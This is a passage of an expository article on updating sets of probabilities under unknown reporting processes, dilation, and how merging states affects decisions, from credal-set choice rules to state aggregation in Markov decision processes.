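After the host opens door 2, the probability that the car is behind the contestant's door is 1/3 if the host chooses evenly when he can open either door, 0 if he opens door 2 only when he has to, and 1/2 if he opens door 2 whenever he can. The naive answer of 1/2 is correct only for the last host. That host opens door 3 only when the car is behind door 2, so if he opens door 3, the probability for the contestant's door is 0. No host's way of choosing makes the naive answer correct for both doors.

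A contestant who knows nothing about the host has to allow every *q* from 0 to 1. The probability that the prize is behind the chosen door then ranges from 0 to 1/2, and the probability that it is behind the other closed door ranges from 1/2 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that the contestant should be undecided between staying and switching, because the two are equally good if *q* = 1, so switching isn't strictly better under every measure. They note that any extra reward for switching, however small, would make the contestant switch. Their conclusion seems too strict, since switching is never worse than staying and is better whenever *q* is less than 1.

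The rules of the game matter more than the host's habits. If the host may also decline to open a door, he might open one only when the contestant has picked the car. The probability that the car is behind the chosen door then ranges from 0 to 1, and a small reward is no longer enough to decide between staying and switching.

Van Ommen and colleagues look for a single measure that performs well whatever the reporting process is. They imagine a game in which the host tries to make the contestant's forecasts as bad as possible. Under two common scoring rules, the contestant's best answer is 1/3 for the chosen door and 2/3 for the other. A contestant who always gives this answer has the same expected score for every *q*, since the score depends only on whether the first choice was right. In the die example, under logarithmic scoring, the best answer to {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and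 1/6 each for 3 and 4. These numbers are useful to an agent that must give a single forecast, but in some similar games the best answer depends on the scoring rule.

### A cautious rule for unknown reporting processes

De Cooman and Zaffalon's conservative updating rule keeps every reporting process that the agent can't exclude. They designed it for classification with missing data, such as diagnosing a patient whose record is incomplete. The agent fills in the missing values in every possible way, conditions on each completed record, and takes the lowest result:

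lower expectation of *g* = minimum over completions *r* of [expected value of *g* given the known values and *r*].

Suppose a patient's test result is missing, and people of the patient's age have a 30% chance of illness if they test positive and a 2% chance if they test negative. The rule gives a probability of illness between 2% and 30%. The patient is more likely to be healthy than ill whatever the missing result is, so the doctor can still diagnose the patient as healthy. If a positive test meant a 60% chance of illness, the rule would leave the diagnosis open.

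The rule assumes that any value might go missing, and that if we knew the value, learning that it had gone missing would give no further information about the illness. For many networks of variables, De Cooman and Zaffalon's algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network.

The rule makes the agent's beliefs much less precise because it ignores how common each completion is. Even if only one patient in a thousand tests positive, the upper probability of illness is 0.3. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove a more general result about reports that no state is certain to produce. If the agent knows nothing about the reporting process and thinks every state that fits the report is possible, its beliefs become vacuous over those states. This applies to the friend who names a category that the object doesn't belong to. After "not blue", red can have any probability from 0 to 1, whatever the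 agent knew about the urn's proportions.

The loss is smaller if the speaker has no choice in some states. In the die example, rolls of 1 and 2 always produce {1, 2, 3, 4}, so the probability of 3 can be at most 1/3. Partial knowledge of the process also reduces the loss. A contestant who knows that *q* is between 0.25 and 0.75 can put the chosen door's probability between 0.2 and about 0.43.

### Dilation

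The contestant who knew nothing about the host gave door 1 a probability of exactly 1/3 at first, but this would have widened to an interval from 0 to 1/2 whichever door the host opened. Statisticians call this dilation. A set of possible reports dilates an event if the event's probability interval after any one of the reports strictly contains its interval beforehand.

An example with two coins has caused more argument. Coin *X* is fair. Coin *Y* has an unknown probability *β* of heads, and the two tosses are independent. Someone who has seen both tosses truthfully says whether they match. The probability of a match is

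1/2 × *β* + 1/2 × (1 − *β*) = 1/2,

whatever *β* is. The probability that both coins land heads is *β*/2, so the probability of heads on *X* given a match is (*β*/2)/(1/2) = *β*. If the coins don't match, it is 1 − *β*. An agent that allows every *β* from 0 to 1 therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, and it knows in advance that this will happen.

Suppose the agent's state space originally covered only *X*, and the agent splits both states to include *Y*. If it uses the pullback alone, it has no opinion about how the coins are related, and hearing how *Y* landed is enough to dilate *X*. Judging the tosses to be independent prevents this, but the report "match" still dilates *X*. That report covers two states, heads on both coins and tails on both coins, one from each original cell.

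An agent that never added *Y* avoids dilation only because it can't express "match" and so can't take the report into account. It keeps its probability of 1/2 that *X* lands heads, but if *β* is 0.9, *X* lands heads in 90% of the trials in which the coins match.

Dilation can make free information unwelcome. Suppose an agent that uses gamma-maximin can choose between a ticket that pays 1 if *X* lands heads and a sure 0.4. Before the announcement, it takes the ticket, which is worth 0.5. After either announcement, the ticket's lower expectation is 0, so it takes the 0.4. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 to choose before the announcement.

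### Critics and a reply

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) argues that dilation makes the earlier beliefs look too precise, the later ones too imprecise, or both. Roger White considers the two coins a decisive counterexample to imprecise probabilities. He argues that the agent knows *X* is fair and can't learn anything about *X* from hearing that it matches a coin about which the agent knows nothing, so the agent's probability for heads should stay at 1/2. But the probability of heads given a match is *β*, so *β* would have to be 1/2, and the agent could not be imprecise about *Y*. Other critics keep the sets and attribute the problem to the updating rule. Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one motive for studying rules under which intervals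 shrink.

James Joyce replies that "match" is highly relevant to *X*. It would be irrelevant only if *β* were exactly 1/2, and the agent has no grounds for assuming that.

Pedersen and Wheeler develop this reply in *Demystifying Dilation*, using theorems by Seidenfeld and Wasserman. If a report dilates an event, the report and the event are negatively correlated under the measures that give the event its lowest probability after the report, and positively correlated under those that give it its highest. With the coins, "match" and heads on *X* are negatively correlated if *β* is below 1/2 and positively correlated if it is above. Dilation could not occur if the report and the event were independent under every measure in the set. But a closed convex set that allows dilation must contain at least one measure under which they are independent. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities*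 (2013) also makes this connection. Dilation is therefore a sign that the agent has not ruled out a connection between the report and the event.

Pedersen and Wheeler also distinguish independence from irrelevance. A report is irrelevant to an event if it leaves the event's lower and upper probabilities unchanged. For a single measure this is the same as independence, but for sets it is weaker. They describe a thick coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, tails with 0.3 and on its edge with 0.4. An announcer says "black" for heads, "white" for tails, and either word for an edge, chosen in some unknown way. For each of two tosses, the lower and upper probabilities of "black" are 0.3 and 0.7, and hearing the announcement for the other toss changes neither. Yet the two announcements may not be independent, because the announcer's choices may depend on each other.

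They also argue that White and Joyce are both partly right. On their view, the agent can accept that "match" and *X* are dependent and still treat "match" as irrelevant to its estimate of *X*, while treating *X* as relevant to "match". This part of the reply is weaker. If every measure gives heads 1/2, a match 1/2, and heads given a match 1/2, then every measure also gives a match 1/2 once the agent learns that *X* landed heads. No single credal set can therefore make "match" irrelevant to *X* and *X* relevant to "match" in the way they want, and they construct the set differently for each direction.

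In their practical argument, the agent bets one euro on how *X* landed whenever the coins match. If it guesses by tossing another fair coin, its expected gain is 0 whatever *β* is, so it loses nothing by keeping to 1/2. But an agent with dilated beliefs can toss a coin too. A better test is to offer the agent, after a match, a ticket that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if *X* landed heads. An agent that keeps to 1/2 will buy it and, if *β* is 0.1, will lose 0.3 per ticket on average, a loss that Joyce's view protects the agent from.

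### The price of avoiding dilation

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare ordinary conditioning of every measure with other rules, including Dempster's rule of conditioning. Dempster's upper probability for *A* given *E* is

(largest probability of *A* and *E* together)/(largest probability of *E*),

where different measures may supply the two numbers. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of "not *A*".

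In the Monty Hall game, if the contestant picks door 1, the largest probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2 is 1/3. The largest probability that he opens door 2 is 2/3. Dempster's rule divides the first by the second, which gives door 1 an upper probability of 1/2. Its lower probability is also 1/2, and both values are the same if he opens door 3. A contestant who follows the rule will sell a ticket that pays 1 if the car is behind door 1 for 1/3 before the host acts and buy it back for 1/2 afterwards, a sure loss of 1/6.

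Dempster's rule can also produce a precise probability where the agent had no opinion. In an example Gong and Meng take from Andrew Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler, and the agent has no opinion about who will win. A witness then says that the boxer won if and only if a fair coin landed heads. Ordinary conditioning makes the coin as uncertain as the fight, whereas Dempster's rule makes the probability that the boxer won exactly 1/2. Gong and Meng conclude that each rule adds its own assumption about a relationship the model leaves unspecified, so the agent has to judge which assumption suits the case.

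### Which updating rules respect a change of representation?

Van Fraassen proved that, for an agent with one probability measure, conditioning is the only update rule that meets two conditions. The agent must give its evidence probability 1 after updating. It must also get the same result whether it updates before or after merging fine cells into coarse ones, provided that the evidence is a union of coarse cells.

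Suppose the evidence covers *n* equally probable states. Swapping the names of any two of them changes neither the measure nor the evidence, so the updated measure can't change either and must give each state 1/*n*. An event that covers *m* of these states therefore gets *m*/*n*, as it would under conditioning. Splitting and merging states extends this result to any rational conditional probability, and an approximation extends it to irrational ones.

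In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (1998) show that the argument fails for sets. When an updating rule returns a set, swapping two names must leave the set unchanged but may change individual measures in it, so De Cooman and Miranda's weak invariance is enough. Grove and Halpern list seven rules that meet van Fraassen's conditions. The table applies them to the three-colour urn after a report of "not blue" that the agent can take at face value.

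| Rule | Probability of red | Further requirement that excludes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition every measure | 0.4 to 0.57 | none |
| Keep only measures that already gave the evidence probability 1 | no measures left | the agent can sometimes learn what it was not already sure of |
| Adopt every measure that gives the evidence probability 1 | 0 to 1 | learning two facts in turn is the same as learning both at once |
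| Condition only the measures that made the evidence most probable | 0.57 | the same |
| Condition on the evidence together with any further event | 0, 1, or 0.4 to 0.57 | a limit on how far one measure can spread out or shift |
| Add the set's boundary, then condition | 0.4 to 0.57 | updating a set means updating its members one by one |
| Return the empty set | no measures left | learning what it already knew changes nothing |

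Grove and Halpern prove that conditioning is the only rule that meets van Fraassen's two conditions and all five further requirements. If we drop the requirement that the agent can sometimes learn something new, exactly one other rule, the one in the second row, also qualifies. Frans Voorbraak calls this rule constraining and argues that it is the better model of an agent that gains information consistent with its earlier beliefs.

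Grove and Halpern find the limit on spreading and shifting less compelling than van Fraassen's conditions. They state it in two versions, either of which is enough for the theorem, and have this reservation about both. In one, a single measure can update to at most one measure. In the other, no event's new probability can exceed a fixed multiple of its conditional probability. They conjecture that a weaker continuity requirement would be enough.

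They also think that the rule in the fourth row, maximum likelihood, may suit some circumstances. Under this rule, updating and merging can be done in either order for every merge whose cells fit the evidence. But in the Monty Hall game, it keeps only the probability distribution under which the host was most likely to open the door he opened. It therefore gives the contestant's chosen door a probability of 1/2 whichever door the host opens, and exposes the contestant to the same sure loss as Dempster's rule.

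## Which decisions survive a change of categories

When an agent merges states, it gives up some of its beliefs. This changes its choices only if those beliefs would have affected them, which depends on the options it faces and the rule it uses to choose.

### Options that pay the same throughout each cell

Suppose the agent with the three-colour urn can choose a ticket that pays 1 on colourful, a ticket that pays 1 on colourless, or a sure 0.5. Each option pays the same on red as on blue, so merging the two colours leaves the expected values at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5.

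Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility depend on the credal set only through the expected values that its measures assign to the options on the menu. If each option has the same utility throughout each coarse cell, merging doesn't change these values, so each rule permits the same options as before. This also holds if the agent later splits its cells again with the pullback, even if the coarse beliefs are imprecise.

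### Other options

Suppose the agent can take either a ticket that pays 1 on blue or a sure 0.25. At first, blue has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, so the ticket is better under every measure. If the agent merges red and blue into colourful, it can no longer express the ticket's payoff. If it then splits colourful again with the pullback, the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 0.7, so the ticket is no longer better under every measure.

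| Rule | Original beliefs | After merging and splitting again |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | takes the ticket (0.3 against 0.25) | takes the sure amount (0 against 0.25) |
| Maximality | permits only the ticket | permits both |
| E-admissibility | permits only the ticket | permits both |

Merging categories and then splitting them again can remove a strict preference under maximality, but can't reverse one. The new credal set contains every measure in the old one, so if the ticket was better under all the old measures, the sure amount can't be better under all the new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interpretation, due to James Joyce, that treats a credal set as a committee whose members each hold precise beliefs. Merging and splitting may add members but removes none, so a unanimous committee may become divided but can't become unanimous for the opposite choice.

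E-admissibility also continues to permit every option it permitted before, because an option that was best under some old measure is still best under that measure. Troffaes observes the same fact in the other direction, that a smaller credal set never permits more options under these two rules. In the example, both options are now E-admissible, because the ticket is best if blue has a probability above 0.25 and the sure amount is best if it is below. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that maximality permits everything that E-admissibility does, so both options must pass maximality too.

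An agent that uses this wider permission to take the sure 0.25 still gives up between 0.05 and 0.25 in expected value, judged by its original beliefs.

Gamma-maximin can reverse a choice because it compares the options' worst cases, and the round trip lowers some more than others. The sure amount keeps its value of 0.25, while the ticket's lower expectation falls from 0.3 to 0, so the agent would now prefer even a sure 0.01 to the ticket. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) also covers the optimistic counterpart, gamma-maximax, which picks the option with the highest upper expectation. An agent using that rule can make the opposite mistake. The agent would at first prefer a sure 0.6 to the blue ticket, whose upper expectation is 0.5, but would take the ticket after the round trip raises that expectation to 0.7.

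### A test for a safe partition

Two options can be safe to compare even if each pays different amounts within a cell. Suppose the agent already holds a ticket on red and can add a ticket on colourful for 0.6. Its total pay-off differs between red and blue whether or not it buys the second ticket, but buying it adds 0.4 in both states.

In general, let *a* and *b* be two options whose difference, *a* − *b*, is constant within each cell. For any measure *P*,

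expected value of *a* − expected value of *b* = sum over cells of *P*(cell) × (difference in that cell).

The right-hand side depends only on the cell totals, which the round trip preserves. If every pair of options on the menu passes this test, maximality and E-admissibility select the same options before and after the round trip, because both rules depend only on the signs of these differences. The agent can also decide without splitting its states again, by picking one option as a reference and calculating how much each other option's payoff differs from it in each cell.

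Gamma-maximin needs a further condition. Suppose the agent's credal set for another urn is the line segment between the probability assignments (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to red, blue and colourless. The agent holds a ticket on red and can buy a ticket on colourless for 0.4. Buying changes its pay-off by −0.4 on both red and blue and by 0.6 on colourless, so the choice meets the test.

| | Lower expectation at first | After merging and splitting again |
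|---|---|---|
| Keep only the red ticket | 0.1 | 0 |
| Buy the colourless ticket as well | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Before the merge, the agent buys the second ticket as insurance, because colourless is most probable when red is least probable. The merge erases that connection, so the agent then declines the ticket. A gamma-maximin decision survives the merge if the options themselves are constant within cells, or if the test is met and the coarse beliefs are precise, as in the original urn. In the second case, the difference between the options has a single expected value, so their worst-case expected values always differ by that amount.

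A partition can fail the test and still preserve a choice. The first menu in the original urn had a ticket on red, a ticket on blue and a sure 0.32. Merging red and blue fails the test, but all three rules give the same verdicts before and after the round trip. An option may also be so much better than the others that imprecision within a cell doesn't affect the choice. A sure 0.8 beats the blue ticket whether the probability of blue is at most 0.5 or at most 0.7.

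For a given credal set, the pullback formula gives an exact condition: a strict preference for *a* over *b* survives if and only if the coarse gamble that pays the smallest value of *a* − *b* in each cell has a positive lower expectation. The constant-difference test is stricter because it ignores the agent's beliefs. It becomes necessary if the partition must work for every credal set and any price attached to an option. Suppose the difference is larger in red than in blue. A price on *a* between the two values makes *a* better in red and worse in blue, so an agent certain of red would lose its preference for *a* when it merged the two.

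### Savage's small worlds

The test also identifies the coarsest safe partition for a menu. The agent puts two states in the same cell if the differences between the options are the same in both. For the choice between the blue ticket and the sure 0.25, this gives {blue, not blue}. Merging red with blue was therefore wrong for that decision, though the agent could safely have merged red with colourless.

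To use this method, the agent must know the menu before it draws its categories. Usually the categories have to be chosen first, as when an engineer decides what a robot's sensors record or an agent decides what to remember. The only partition that is safe for every menu is the one that merges nothing, since a menu might offer a choice between tickets on any two states. Even a short list of expected menus may require full detail. If one decision requires {colourful, colourless} and another requires {blue, not blue}, an agent must keep all three colours to be safe for both.

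Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Each state of what he called a small world is a set of states of a larger world, and a consequence that is definite in the small world may be a gamble in the larger one. Someone deciding whether to buy a car may treat owning it as a sure benefit, although its worth depends on many future events. Savage could not give a general rule for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might have to rest on judgement and experience.

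His idea suggests another way to keep a decision through a merge. Before merging red and blue into colourful, the agent can record the blue ticket's value in a colourful state, which is between 0.3/0.7 and 0.5/0.7, or about 0.43 to 0.71. It then treats the ticket as a prize of that value. Multiplying by the 0.7 probability of colourful gives back 0.3 to 0.5, so the agent still prefers the ticket to a sure 0.25.

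The agent can do the same for the red ticket, which is worth about 0.29 to 0.57 in a colourful state. But if it stores only these two intervals, it loses the fact that the two tickets together always pay 1 in a colourful state. It would then value the pair at no less than 0.5, although the pair was worth exactly 0.7 under its original beliefs. This method therefore protects only the options and combinations whose values the agent recorded in advance.

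### How much a merge must preserve

When choices come in sequence, an option's value also depends on where it leads. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered the common ways of merging states in a decision process by how much they preserve. They summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table lists the requirements from strictest to loosest, and each row also allows every merge that the rows above it allow. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience.

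| What merged states must have in common | Is the merged model's best policy also best in the original? | Does Q-learning lead to a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of entering each cell | yes | yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | yes | yes |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes | yes |
| A best action and its value | yes | yes, though its estimates may never settle |
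| A best action | not always | not always |

The first row is bisimulation. Walsh and colleagues illustrate three of the other rows with an agent that crosses a grid whose states also include a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour, but doing so never helps and carries a penalty that grows with the colour's present value. To preserve the value of every action, the agent must track the colour, because the colour determines the penalty. To preserve only the best action and its value, it can ignore the colour and track its two coordinates. The best action depends on just one coordinate, but an agent that tracks only that coordinate and plans in the merged model ends up with a worse policy.

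A smaller example, from Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, shows how the last row can fail. An agent cares only about its immediate reward and has two actions, α and β, in each of two states:

| | Reward for α | Reward for β |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| State 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Action α is better than β in both states, so the states share a best action. But α always leads to state 0, while β leads to each state half the time. If the agent merges the states and judges each action by its long-run average, α earns 1/6, because an agent that keeps using α is always in state 0. β earns 1/4, so the agent wrongly picks β. The error arises because the averages weight the two states differently for each action. If the agent allowed every weighting but applied the same one to both actions, α would be better under all of them, and the agent would keep α even under maximality.

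### Good policies from an inaccurate model

Merging states usually leaves a process that is not Markov, so an agent that wants a Markov model has to choose how to weight the states in each cell. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that different weights give a range of models. Hutter proved that if the merged states agree closely enough in the value of every action, any of these models is good enough for choosing actions.

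He allows the environment to depend on its whole history in any way at all. The agent maps each history to one of a small number of states, then builds a Markov decision process on those states by averaging with any weights it likes. Suppose that for each action, the best achievable values differ by at most ε among the histories in a cell. The best policy for the averaged model then loses at most

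2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the true environment, where γ is the discount factor. If ε is 0, nothing is lost. The agent can also learn such a model by counting how often each state follows each state and action, as if the process were Markov, provided that long-run frequencies are well behaved.

One of his examples shows how a model can forecast badly and still give the right values. It has four states in two cells, which can be called "poor" and "good", and no choice of action matters. With γ = 0.5, the states in the good cell are worth 4/3 and those in the poor cell 2/3. The two poor states reach 2/3 in different ways:

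- the first gives no reward now but always leads to the good cell, so it is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3;
- the second gives a reward of 1/6 and leads to each cell half the time, so it is worth 1/6 + 0.5 × (1/2 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

An agent that merges the two poor states with equal weight will estimate that a poor state leads to the good cell with probability 3/4 and has an average reward of 1/12. Each estimate is wrong for both states, but the errors cancel, so the model still gives the poor cell its correct value of 2/3. The errors also cancel under any other weighting.

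This matters for the view that an agent should widen its beliefs to cover a merge, because the way it widens them affects the values it calculates. If the agent puts separate intervals around the reward and the transition probability, it must allow for a state with no reward and only an even chance of reaching the good cell, so its lower value falls below 2/3. If it keeps each state's reward together with that state's transition probabilities, its lower and upper values are both exactly 2/3, even though it can still be very unsure of what will happen next.

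Hutter takes the idea to its limit by rounding the value of every action to a grid and merging all histories that round to the same numbers. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that loses at most ε′ then needs no more than

(3/(ε′ × (1 − γ)³))^(number of actions)

states, however large the world is. That isn't necessarily a small number. If γ is 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. Keeping the loss to 1 with two actions takes up to 9 million states, and each further action multiplies the limit by 3,000. Merging histories that share a best action and have nearly the same best value would need far fewer, but Hutter could prove that this is safe only when the values are exactly equal. He left the approximate case open.

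The larger obstacle is that the agent must know the value of every action before it can draw these cells, and if it knew those values, it would not need to merge anything. Hutter answers that the agent can instead search a large class of partitions for a good one, without requiring the merged process to be Markov. *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that draws the cells while solving the problem. It alternates between updating every state and making less computationally demanding updates to groups of states whose current values differ by at most ε. Its estimates end up within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the true values, but it needs access to the full process throughout.

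An agent can therefore choose well without accurate coarse beliefs, and accurate ones guarantee good choices only if the cells also capture every difference between its options. The agent with the urn assigned colourful exactly the right probability, 0.7, but gamma-maximin still led it to give up the better ticket.

### Recent results on merging for the sake of decisions

*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that preserves best policies and is strictly weaker than requiring merged states to have matching rewards and transitions. Each coarse state stands for a fixed mixture of fine states, and one step of the fine process from any of these mixtures must produce a combination of the same mixtures.

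Suppose red objects become colourless with probability 0.2 and blue ones with probability 0.6, but any object that is colourful at the next step is red with probability 3/4, whatever it was before. Red and blue cannot be merged exactly because their probabilities of becoming colourless differ. But if "colourful" means red with probability 3/4 and blue with probability 1/4, a colourful object becomes colourless with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3 at every step. The value of each coarse state is then the weighted average of the values of its fine states. Zhao and colleagues prove that if such a coarse chain exists for every policy, the best policies in the fine and coarse models correspond.

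An agent with a credal set may not know the starting mixture, and so may be unable to use this result at first. In the urn example, red makes up anywhere from 2/7 to 4/7 of the colourful objects. After one step the mixture is three to one whatever it was at the start, so the agent can use the result from then on.

Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, separate two ways in which a merge can do harm. They compare the value that a merged model gives each state with the best value achievable there, and prove that the gap is at most

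(2ε + δ)/(1 − γ).

Here ε is half the largest difference in best values within any cell, and δ measures what the agent loses by having to act the same way throughout a cell. The earlier example of two doors shows why δ is needed. Both states have a best value of 1, so ε is 0, but an agent that merges them wins only half the time if the states are equally likely. Grouping states by their best values alone would allow this merge, but Hutter's condition rules it out because opening the left door is worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

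In *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), the agent plans with coarse actions and carries out each one through a detailed routine that can still use the fine state, so it need not take the same action throughout a cell. The paper bounds the loss by how far these routines fall short of the coarse model's predictions. This method does not help an agent that has permanently lost the fine distinctions.

### When the goals change

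A merge that preserves only the best actions, or only their values, is guaranteed to work for only one set of rewards. The two poor states in Hutter's example were both worth 2/3, but if the agent is now offered a prize for being in the good cell at the next step, it wins every time from the first state and only half the time from the second. The merged model gives both states the same chance of winning, which is 3/4 or another figure depending on the weights. A merge that preserves the transition probabilities would still work after this change, as long as the new prize also depended only on the cells.

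An agent that expects its tasks to vary can try to merge categories with several tasks in mind. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of tasks, finding which features matter in each, and keeping every feature that mattered in at least one. Their guarantees for new tasks assume a large sample. With a small sample or an unusual new task, the agent may have discarded a feature it needs.

Alternatively, the agent can keep access to the fine states and redraw its cells as its goals change. Guan and colleagues' algorithm starts with large cells on a map, splits a cell when its parts seem to offer better choices than the whole, and merges cells again when the gain is too small to justify the extra ones. In one maze, it used 34 cells for 256 locations and ignored some narrow corridors that offered shorter routes. When the researchers halved the penalty for extra cells, it used 55 and took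 the corridors. When they moved the goal to the opposite corner of a grid, an agent that started with its old cells learned the new task faster than one that started afresh. The agent with the old cells split the area around the new goal but also kept some needless detail near the old goal.

There are limits to how much an agent with many possible goals can afford to forget. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of a series of steps, up to some maximum length *n*. They assume that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is now its failure rate. They prove that an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

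√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where *P* is the true probability.

The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals, such as "at most *k* of the next objects you treat become colourless" and "more than *k* do". A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so the observer can estimate the probability from the value of *k* at which the agent switches. If the true probability is 0.2, the failure rate is 0.1 and goals can have up to 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most about 0.06. An agent that merged red and blue, which fade at different rates, and kept only one rate for both could not do this well on goals that mention the two colours separately.

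The original proof covers agents that don't randomise and that see the full state of a finite environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that a much smaller collection of goals is enough. However, Richens and colleagues prove that the conclusion fails for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. An observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

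These theorems allow an agent to ignore some distinctions in the world. If all its possible goals concern only whether objects are colourful, and red and blue objects fade at the same rate, the agent can merge red and blue into one category and treat the resulting process as its environment. The theorems then imply that it must know how often colourful objects fade, but not how often red ones turn blue.
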